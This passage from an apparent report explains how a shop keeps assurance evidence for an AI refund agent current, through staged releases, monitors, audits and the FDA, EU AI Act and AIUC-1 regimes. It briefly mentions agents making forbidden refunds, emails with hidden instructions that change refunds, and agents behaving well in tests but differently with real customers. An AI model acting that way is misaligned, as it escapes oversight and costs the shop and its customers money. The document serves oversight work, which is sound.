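*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns against merging proofs, test statistics and field observations into one confidence score, because they differ in strength and rest on different assumptions. The shop may have a belief of 0.95 that its agent asks for photos, and a proof that the payment service never pays out more than 10,000 dollars a day. Averaging the two would hide that the proof still holds when the agent misbehaves.

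### Confidence gained in quiet periods

Herd and colleagues describe a monitor that counts a frame with no cones as a success. An hour on an empty road would therefore raise the belief that the software detects cones.

The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose that in tests before release, the agent asked for a photo in 97 of 100 damage claims that needed one. The shop then has a quiet week of 14,000 cases, of which only 20 are damage claims without a photo, and the agent handles all 20 correctly. The result depends on what the shop counts:

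| | Successes | Failures | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 97 | 3 | 0.951 | 0.020 |
| After the quiet week, counting every case | 14,097 | 3 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| After the quiet week, counting only the 20 relevant cases | 117 | 3 | 0.959 | 0.016 |

If the shop counts every case, it becomes almost certain of a claim it has barely tested. It should count only cases in which the agent could have broken the rule. Even those may all be easy, so the shop should also count difficult kinds of cases separately, such as those with angry customers or several broken items in one order.

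Old evidence can also lose weight over time. Herd and colleagues suggest letting uncertainty grow when no new evidence arrives, though they leave the details to later work. If the shop reduced its old counts by 10 percent a week and had no relevant cases for ten weeks, belief would fall from 0.951 to 0.917 and uncertainty would rise from 0.020 to 0.054. The shop could restore its confidence by running damage claims through a test copy of the agent that has the agent's current notes.

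### Tracing evidence to what it rests on

Indicators respond only after the agent's behaviour has changed. When the shop knows that part of the configuration has changed, it can check straight away which evidence still applies, provided it has recorded what each item of evidence depends on. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends attaching assumptions to the claims and evidence that depend on them, so that people can review the assumptions and notice when one fails.

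Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, describes software that does part of this work. Each record holds a test result, the measure used, the conditions of the test and a hash of the exact component that the testers examined. The records form a graph that leads from evidence to claims. When someone changes a component, the software marks it, follows the graph to everything that depends on it, and checks only that part again. A small version for the refund agent could be a table:

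| Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The payment service rejects refunds above 200 dollars | Payment service, cap setting |
| The monitor blocks damage refunds without a photo | Monitor, format of refund requests |
| The agent handled 3,000 test cases without a forbidden refund | Model, instructions, tool descriptions, notes, cap, policy, mix of cases |
| The monitor catches 90 percent of harmful calls | Monitor, kinds of mistake the agent makes |
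| Reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful calls they see | Reviewers, approval screen, number of alarms |
| The agent halts within five seconds of an order to stop | Software around the agent, credentials |

The method fails if the table omits a link. For example, the reviewers' catch rate depends indirectly on the model, because a model that triggers more alarms leaves reviewers less time for each. If nobody recorded that link, the catch rate would still look valid after a model change had made it wrong.

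### Three changes to the refund agent

When the shop switches to a new model version, the tests of the payment cap, the photo rule and the stop control still apply, but the shop has to rerun the 3,000 test cases. The monitor's catch rate may no longer hold either, since the new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The shop should therefore plant faults in some of the new trajectories and compare the number of alarms with the old model's. If alarms rise from 300 to 600 a day, reviewing a day's alarms takes 30 hours instead of 15, and the shop has to measure its reviewers' performance again.

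*A reworded tool description.* Suppose the payment tool's description changes from "refunds an order" to "refunds an order quickly and easily". The payment service's code hasn't changed, so the evidence about the cap and the photo rule still holds. But the model reads the description in every case, so all 3,000 test cases depend on it. Vaid's comparison, which added one sentence, showed that small changes in wording can matter a great deal.

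A full re-test may still be excessive. The shop could start with the cases where a push towards quick refunds would do the most harm, such as damage claims without a photo. If 300 of these claims produce no forbidden refund, their failure rate is below 1 percent, by the 3/n rule. They make up 1 percent of all cases, so they would add at most one forbidden refund every five days. This result covers only these claims, so the shop has to assume that the new wording does no harm elsewhere, or check that with a smaller random sample.

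Raising the refund cap from 200 to 500 dollars leaves the model and the notes unchanged, but it lets the agent do something it couldn't do in the tests. None of the 3,000 test cases contains a payment between 200 and 500 dollars, so they give no direct evidence about such payments. They still support the claim for smaller refunds, unless the higher cap changes how the agent or its customers behave, for example by giving dishonest customers more to gain.

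Suppose 50 cases a day concern refunds between 200 and 500 dollars. If the shop tests 300 such cases and finds no forbidden refund, the agent could still make a forbidden refund every two days, each costing up to 500 dollars. The new cap is as easy to test as the old one. The shop also has to raise its cap of 200 dollars per order, or the service will still refuse a refund of 300 dollars.

Other claims also depend on the cap, though less obviously. All 50 refunds exceed 100 dollars, so they need approval and add two and a half hours of review a day. At an average of 300 dollars, they total 15,000 dollars, above the daily limit of 10,000. If the shop raises that limit too, its proof still works with the new figure, but its maximum daily loss rises. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an update that preserves a component's contract with the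 rest of the system may need only local checks, while a change at a boundary may invalidate several claims. Here, changing the cap affects more of the case than rewording the description does.

### Changes without a clear date

The table is useful only when somebody notices a change. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the same difficulty in US rules for medical devices, which require makers to verify a device again after a design change. A generative AI device may get worse without any single change that would trigger a new verification. The refund agent's notes change 2,000 times a day, and customers change their habits without telling the shop.

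The shop therefore needs other triggers. When an indicator is breached, the shop should re-test the assurance claim it bears on. Regular re-tests, for instance on 300 damage claims every Sunday, can catch slow changes that no indicator covers. The test copy needs the agent's current notes, which by then include about 14,000 new ones.

*Accountable partial understanding* proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which is how long it takes to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies. An auditor deliberately alters an instruction, widens a permission or cuts off a data feed, then times how long the affected claims take to show as doubtful. If the shop compares the hashes of its tool descriptions once a night, the average delay after a change is 12 hours. In that time, the agent handles 1,000 cases under a claim the shop can no longer support. Comparing the hashes before every case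 would remove the delay, but it can't detect a supplier's unannounced change to the model, because the shop has no copy of the model to hash.

### Releasing a changed agent in stages

While a claim is in doubt, an organization can narrow the agent's authority instead of stopping the agent or trusting it fully. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends narrowing authority when there is less evidence or assumptions become less certain. People should set the limits beforehand, because an agent that sets its own could keep powers that the evidence no longer justifies.

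After a model change, the shop could give the new version a small share of cases and a low cap. Staff would handle larger refunds. If the agent makes no forbidden refund at any stage, the 3/n rule gives these limits:

| Clean cases so far | Share of cases | Largest refund | Upper limit on forbidden refunds | Highest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in tests | 10 percent, or 200 a day | 50 dollars | 2 a day | 100 dollars a day |
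| 1,000 live | 50 percent, or 1,000 a day | 100 dollars | 3 a day | 300 dollars a day |
| 3,000 live | All, or 2,000 a day | 200 dollars | 2 a day | 400 dollars a day |

The first stage takes five days and the second takes two. But a lower cap also limits what the shop can learn, because an agent that can pay only 50 dollars provides no record of how it makes 150-dollar payments. The shop can reduce this problem by letting the agent propose larger refunds, recording the proposals and having staff decide. Staff also have to check all 3,000 live cases, since an unchecked case isn't known to be clean.

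If a release goes badly, the shop can return to an earlier version. Zhao gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents, and whose rate of factual errors rises from 2 to 5 percent in operation. The system alerts engineers at 3 percent and automatically restores the previous version above 4 percent. The 5 percent figure comes from a sample of 1,000 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3.8 and 6.5 percent. The alert is clearly justified because that whole range is above 3 percent, but the return to the old version is only just justified because the range starts below 4 percent.

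Going back to the previous version may not help in this example anyway. Zhao attributes the rise to users asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, and the previous version would face the same questions. Returning to an earlier version works when the update caused the fault, so the shop should check that it did before relying on a rollback.

Restoring an old version may also create a new configuration. If the shop restores October's model in December, that model will read December's notes and call December's tools, a combination nobody has tested. October's test results apply only if the shop also restores October's notes and tools, or shows that the changes to them don't matter. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. The restored agent should have the same narrow authority as a new one until the shop has checked it.

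### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on some future changes with the agency before a device goes on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for these changes include the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

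The practice predates the guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. But experience with systems like the refund agent is lacking. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

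The refund agent's owner could still use much of the idea. Its plan could list the three changes described above, with the test cases and pass mark for each. The shop would set each pass mark before seeing any results, so it couldn't lower the mark to suit a version it already wanted to release. Any change not on the list would go to a full review.

Each pass mark should be a fixed limit. If the plan instead let each new version's rate of forbidden refunds exceed the previous version's by up to 0.1 percentage points, ten updates could all pass and together raise the rate by a full percentage point, or 20 more forbidden refunds a day.

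Changes that nobody can list in advance are harder to handle. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that generative devices may change through their model, prompts, retrieval methods, safeguards and the logic that coordinates them. A plan can list these parts, but not the contents of every note an agent will write. It could instead set rules for the notes, such as banning any that recommend skipping a check, and require regular tests of the agent's behaviour. This gives weaker assurance than approving a known change, because a note takes effect at once and the test may come a week later.

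The shop could close this gap by holding new notes in a separate store while the agent continued to read last week's tested notes. On Sunday, the shop would test the agent with the new batch and release the batch only if the agent passed. This would turn 14,000 small changes into one dated change with its own test result. But the agent would learn more slowly. If a shipment of kettles had faulty handles, the agent couldn't use its notes about the fault until the following week. The agent could also pass the test despite a harmful note in the batch, if no test case led it to retrieve that note.

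The shop can't hold back changes in its environment, such as a new kind of fraud, or changes that a supplier makes without notice. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that raises similar problems. According to Covington, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates to another company's model, for example through contracts or technical controls, and whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that, under the approach in the discussion paper, testers would evaluate the final device as configured for real use, not the model alone. For the shop, that would mean testing the agent with its instructions, tools and notes.

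The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if makers monitored their devices closely afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar tradeoff, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. The tradeoff is more reasonable when early harm is small and easy to reverse. The shop can accept some doubt about 50-dollar refunds because monitoring limits the loss, but monitoring after release would do little for a patient who had already taken the wrong dose. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper sets no policy.

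### The cost of frequent re-testing

Computer time is probably a small part of the cost of a re-test, because people have to check the results. Checking 3,000 cases at two minutes each takes 100 hours. A shop would need two or three full-time checkers to run the full test every week, and more than a dozen to run it every day.

Whether a re-test is worth its cost depends on how likely the change is to be harmful. Suppose checking costs 30 dollars an hour, so the full test costs 3,000 dollars and a targeted test of 300 cases costs 300. Suppose also that a harmful change would cost 1,000 dollars a day and go unnoticed for ten days. If one model update in three is harmful, skipping the test costs about 3,300 dollars on average, and the full test is worthwhile if it catches nearly all harmful updates. If one rewording in 50 is harmful, the average is 200 dollars, and even the targeted test costs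 more than it saves. The shop might then rely on its indicators for minor rewordings, provided it stops claiming the old failure rate for the reworded agent. A shop could replace these invented numbers with ones from its own records of past changes.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the shop had 50 independent indicators, and each crossed its threshold by chance in 2 percent of weeks, at least one would do so in 64 percent of weeks. Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. This prevents the shop from repeatedly narrowing and restoring the agent's authority, but it delays the response to a real fault. The shop could wait for a second bad day before changing the agent's share of cases, but act at once on a confirmed payment to the wrong person.

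### Whether people can keep the argument up to date

Zhao argues that document-based certification, which can take years, is unworkable for systems that receive new models weekly or even daily. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a versioned safety case after each round of design or testing.

The argument is convincing for the evidence but less so for the reasoning. No one can read 14,000 notes a week and decide what each means for the case. But a careful employee could maintain the six-row table for the refund agent by hand, and the claims in it would rarely change. Software is most useful for recording versions, comparing hashes and marking evidence as out of date. People still have to decide whether the claims are the right ones and whether the table is missing a link.

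Automation can also update a figure without new evidence. In Zhao's example, a collection of 8,000 documents has an accuracy score of 0.95, and someone adds 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80. The software records the weighted average, 0.92, for the combined collection without a full re-evaluation. That score may describe the documents fairly, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot's answers will be right. If half of the users' questions concerned the new documents, the average weighted by use would be 0.875, and contradictions between old and new documents could lower accuracy further. For judgments that are hard to measure simply, Zhao has an expert sign a review, and the software won't release the system without it.

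There is little evidence yet on how well such systems work in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and documenting machine learning systems in use. Many propose a design or prototype, and fewer test one in realistic operation or over a long period. The tools often detect or document problems in one part of a system but rarely connect signals from operation with records, responsible people and evidence of compliance. The two people who screened the studies often disagreed about which to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

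Faster updates also create more work for reviewers. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, observes that developers have worked hard on writing safety cases for self-driving vehicles, but systematic methods for evaluating them remain underdeveloped. Wagner's method compares a developer's argument with cases that others have already reviewed, then assesses the quality of the evidence, and repeats this during development. For the refund agent, a reviewer could examine the whole argument once a quarter and, between those reviews, only the claims the software has marked. The reviewer should also check a few unmarked claims each time, because a missing link in the table would leave a false claim unmarked.

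## What auditors, standards and laws require at each stage

The shop's own reviewers can keep its assurance case up to date, but customers, insurers and regulators may want an opinion from someone the shop doesn't employ. Auditors have long given such opinions on business systems. They assess separately whether a control is suitably designed and whether it operated effectively.

### Design at a date and operation over a period

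In a SOC 2 report, an auditor follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine how a service company protects customers' data and keeps its systems running. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether those controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

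Under the shop's rule, a person must approve every refund above 100 dollars. For a Type 1 report, the auditor reads the rule, inspects the software settings and perhaps follows one refund through the approval step. The shop could supply nearly all of this evidence before release. For a Type 2 report, the auditor needs records of real refunds.

A control can be well designed and still operate badly, or the reverse. Requiring a reviewer to approve large refunds is sensible, but the control operates badly if the software skips approval whenever the reviewers' queue is full. If reviewers carefully check every large refund but the forbidden refunds are all for $60, too small to need review, the control has operated perfectly but gives almost no support to the claim that the agent pays no forbidden refunds.

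### Sampling six months of refunds

Auditors rarely check every case. Suppose the agent made 9,000 refunds above 100 dollars in six months. The auditor draws 60 at random and checks whether an authorised person approved each one before the money left. If all 60 were approved in time, the upper limit on missing approvals under the 3/n rule is about 5 percent, or 450 refunds. With a sample of 25, the limit is about 11 percent, or 1,000 refunds.

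Random sampling can also miss failures that happen close together. If the approval step was off for one week out of 26, a random sample of 60 refunds would miss the failure about 10 percent of the time, and a sample of 25 would miss it about 38 percent of the time. A sample of 26 refunds, one from each week, would be certain to catch it.

Auditors need fewer samples to test ordinary software. The bank's 200-dollar cap gives the same result for the same request, so the auditor can test a few amounts and then check that nobody changed the setting during the period. This doesn't work for a language model that judges refunds, so the auditor has to sample its decisions as they would a human reviewer's.

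### One opinion on several agents

Suppose the supplier replaces the refund agent's model after four months of a six-month audit period. The old version skipped the photo in 1 percent of damage claims that needed one, and the new version skips it in 10 percent. The average over the whole period is 4 percent, which is neither version's rate. A customer who reads the report the following month is using the new version, which has the 10 percent rate.

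The auditor could report on each version separately, but each would then have a smaller sample. If the auditor sampled 60 damage claims spread evenly over the period, about 40 would come from the old version and 20 from the new one. If all 60 were clean, the upper limits would be 7 and 14 percent, so the evidence would be weaker for the version still in use.

A Type 2 report has to describe significant changes during the period, which helps only if the shop knew about them. The agent saves about 360,000 notes in six months, and no auditor can give an opinion on the configuration that results from each one. An auditor could reasonably give one opinion on the controls that stayed fixed, such as the cap and the log, and report the agent's behaviour by model version, showing the last few weeks separately.

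### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most demanding duties cover only high-risk systems. These include AI used for recruitment or credit scoring, and AI built into certain regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. Companies that follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching duties.

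The refund agent is probably not high-risk, since handling refunds isn't on the list. The shop would still have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the delay doesn't cover this duty. The Act also applies to a shop based outside the EU if it puts its own system into service in the EU, according to the version of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

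The same software could become high-risk in a different job. Suppose the shop adapts its agent to rank job applicants. Four articles of the Act, all of which Bengio and colleagues discuss in relation to agents, would then require evidence from both before and after release:

| Article | Duty | Evidence before release | Evidence during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Complete logs of test cases | Logs of real cases without gaps |
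| 14, human oversight | People can override the system's output and stop it | A working stop control | Whether staff notice errors and step in |
| 15, robustness | The system withstands errors, and one that keeps learning has safeguards against feedback loops | Tests of the system and its safeguards | Whether past rankings distort new ones |
| 72, monitoring after release | The provider collects and analyses data on performance | A monitoring plan | The data and what the provider did about it |

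The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the shop is both. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Providers must correct faults and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

The EU AI Act requires monitoring throughout a system's life but sets no general interval for repeating tests. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the European Commission must issue guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template, but providers still need a plan and a working monitoring system.

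A limited live trial before release would also come under the Act. Bengio and colleagues note that Article 60 requires registration, participants' consent and plans for withdrawal when a provider tests a high-risk system in real conditions. The European Union's amendment extends this kind of testing, also with safeguards, to AI in regulated products.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

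If the supplier unexpectedly replaced the model behind the applicant-ranking agent, and the agent's rankings became too inaccurate to comply, the change would probably qualify. A harmless rewording of a tool description probably wouldn't. In both cases the shop has to test the agent to answer the legal question, because the change has put its earlier test results in doubt.

For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented, much as the FDA's predetermined change control plans do. Lawmakers drafted this exemption before agents with long memories were common, and it is unclear whether saving notes counts as learning. Even if it does, a sentence in the documentation saying that the agent keeps notes doesn't determine how well it will perform after 360,000 of them. A provider that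 tested each weekly batch against fixed pass marks would have a better argument for the exemption.

Who enforces the rules depends partly on who made the model. Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The Office can impose fines and withdraw a system from the market. If a company builds its system on another company's model, a national authority generally supervises it. That authority would assess an agent whose most important component comes from a supplier that the AI Office may supervise separately.

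### Government guidance without legal force

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues quote its call for assurance after deployment that an agent "works as expected and is not affected by model drift". The framework also recommends that organisations decide which actions need a person's approval, and lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. The shop can choose these checkpoints before release, but it needs records of the agent's usual behaviour to recognise unusual behaviour.

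The May 2026 guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries is also advisory. It recommends against giving agents broad access, and the shop can test its limits on access in advance. According to Bengio and colleagues, the guidance also treats unexpected group behaviour and failures that spread between agents as a main obstacle to wider use. Tests of a single agent provide little evidence about either.

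Bengio and colleagues' report, the companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, sets out ten principles for managing agents, including one for release and one for operation. Validated deployment means that the criteria for release match the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. Runtime assurance means that the agent's accumulated memory and actions continue to satisfy whatever the testers validated. Unlike a Type 2 audit, which examines a period that has already ended, runtime assurance is supposed to detect drift early enough for someone to correct it before it does harm.

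The report assigns different work to each party:

| Party | Validated deployment | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build test environments and scoring methods | Build memory checkpoints for rollback, and check information before the agent stores it |
| Deployer | Decide how much autonomy to grant, and when to expand or restrict it | Separate sessions, set thresholds for intervention, and manage what memory keeps |
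| Cloud platform | No separate duty | Contain each session and clear it at the end |
| Outside evaluator | Test the agent in realistic conditions | No separate duty |

Responsibility for monitoring drift is shared, and the monitoring has to run independently of the agent. If the shop bought its refund agent from a vendor, it could set a sensible threshold for rolling back the notes and then find that the vendor had built no checkpoints. A contract should settle these responsibilities before release.

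Outside evaluators have a listed role only in validated deployment, although Bengio and colleagues say validation needs continual reassessment. It is therefore unclear who outside the deployer checks its monitoring once the agent is live.

The contributors call their findings exploratory. They compiled practices partly from companies' own documents, so the convergence they report shows that many organisations recommend or have adopted similar measures, but it is much weaker evidence that the measures work.

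### Monitoring methods at an early stage

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, looked at the state of monitoring for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report, NIST AI 800-4, imposes no duties. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six kinds of monitoring, and the researchers used the same categories for the papers:

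| Category | NIST's question in brief | A measure for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed or delayed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether reviewers understand the approval screen |
| Security | Does it resist attacks and misuse? | Emails with hidden instructions that change a refund |
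| Compliance | Does it follow rules and directives? | Customer records kept too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on customers across many shops with similar agents |

The shop's top claim falls mostly in the first row. An agent could do well in that row and still leak addresses or confuse its reviewers, so a company that reports only "monitoring results" should say which kind of results it means.

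Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are at an early stage. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Obstacles include the difficulty of detecting drift, recording events across systems in different places and recognising deceptive behaviour, as well as companies' reluctance or inability to share information about models and incidents. Open questions include how often to monitor.

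The workshops took place well before the agent incidents of 2026, and the report covers generative AI in general. Some tools have improved since, but a law or standard that requires "effective monitoring" still relies on methods that specialists had not agreed on when NIST published the report in March 2026.

### AIUC-1 and testing every three months

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its July 2026 release has 51 active requirements on subjects such as data access, tool calls and plans for failures. A company follows it by choice or because a customer insists. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes how certification works. External auditors assess the controls, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the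 certificate. There is also an annual reassessment.

Five requirements call for outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's role, risks the customer has defined, invented information, and unauthorised tool calls. A sixth requirement, on resistance to attacks, includes testing at least every three months among its recommended controls.

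AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The assessed company supplies the settings that restrict tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report lists any faults, repairs and remaining risk. The company, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

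For the shop, the tester might ask for a 250-dollar refund and confirm that the agent can't pay it. Friday's 60-dollar kettle refund is harder to catch, because the agent used the right tool and stayed within the limit. The quarterly tests might never include such a case unless the shop listed refunds without photos among its own risks.

These tests are also closer to repeated deployment evidence than to a record of live conduct. An agent may behave well in constructed test cases every quarter but behave differently with real customers. The standard separately requires activity logs, and an auditor needs both the logs and the test results.

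Three months between tests is a long time for an agent that saves 2,000 notes a day. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will happen 45 days before the next test on average. In that time, a note that caused four forbidden refunds a day would cause about 180, unless the shop's monitor or staff caught it first.

AIUC-1 also requires a company to run internal tests before it releases changes that need formal approval, but the company documents which changes those are. AIUC's advice to the Board is stricter. AIUC would treat a change as material if it could reasonably alter the risk, weaken a control or undermine an earlier conclusion. Its examples include changes to models, permissions, memory and the customer population. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment where a company can show which parts the change doesn't affect. Under this definition, almost any of the refund agent's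 notes might be material, which is another reason to test them in batches.

### Who must act, how often and with what result

| Text | Force | Who produces operating evidence | How often | If the evidence is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Contract or choice | The company, with an auditor testing samples | Over the chosen period | The auditor reports exceptions and may qualify the opinion |
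| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider and deployer | Throughout the system's life | Correction, incident reports, possible fines or withdrawal |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The organisation using the agent | Continuously | The organisation decides |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | None | Developer, deployer and platform, by task | Continuously | The deployer intervenes at its own threshold |
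| AIUC-1 | Contract or choice | The company, its auditor and outside testers | Tests at least every three months | The company plans repairs, and AIUC decides on the certificate |

Among these, only the EU Act can force a company to take an agent off the market, and its duties for high-risk systems don't apply for another year. AIUC-1 has the clearest timetable, but a company that fails may just go without a certificate. That can still be costly if large customers refuse to buy from it.

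The Act and AIUC-1 also leave the most important step to the shop, which has to decide in advance how many forbidden refunds should lead it to lower its cap or stop the agent. A quarterly test or a monitoring plan doesn't determine that number.

### Outside assurance

The shop's own reviewers know its systems best, but they may share the assumptions of the people who built the agent, and they may face pressure from a manager who wants a release before Christmas. AIUC recommends considering an outside assessor when a company lacks the skill, independence or access to evidence, or when the agent has substantial authority or affects critical operations. An outside assessment also helps customers, few of whom could examine the agent themselves.

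The assignment determines what an outside assessor adds. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes confirming a developer's work from testing with independent methods. Confirmation includes repeating the developer's tests and reviewing how it reached its conclusions. Repeating the shop's 3,000 clean cases could expose a false report or a scoring mistake, but not a double refund after a lost payment confirmation if none of the cases included a lost confirmation. To find that error, the assessor has to write new cases, as when a model from another company found harmful changes that Zabolotnii's checker had missed.

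The shop can give an assessor access to its own logs and notes, but not to the supplier's model or record of changes. AIUC suggests that companies pool some of their assurance of shared suppliers, so that each customer doesn't have to investigate the same model. Such a review would not show whether the shop had set its refund cap correctly, so AIUC also wants a separate assessment of each important deployment. Inside AI companies, proposals such as METR's call for private interviews with staff to cover what logs leave out.

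The skills needed for these audits are also scarce. An assessor of the refund agent must understand returns policy, payment systems and language models, and must estimate how often a rare failure occurs without an agreed method for doing so. Rao and colleagues list hiring people with AI skills among the general difficulties of monitoring. An auditor without these skills can confirm that a monitor exists and that staff signed the weekly report, but may never ask how many harmful calls the monitor misses.

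The company under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor, which threatens the auditor's independence. Zeltser raises this concern about both SOC 2 and AIUC-1, along with the company's freedom to define the audit's scope. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. A shop could certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours, and careless customers might assume that the certificate covered the agent that pays refunds.

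Unusually, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs technical tests and issues the certificates. For ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, companies go to accredited certification bodies, and the AICPA governs SOC 2. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC set out to build insurance alongside audits and certification, with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic. Insurance could make AIUC stricter, since an insurer that bears losses from certified agents has a reason to find their faults. It could also lead AIUC to concentrate on losses that result in claims and overlook errors that are unlikely to, such as wrongly refusing a customer a $60 refund.

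AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create false confidence in many places at once. If a thousand shops used the same quarterly test, and it included no case of a lost payment confirmation, all their agents could pass with the same fault.
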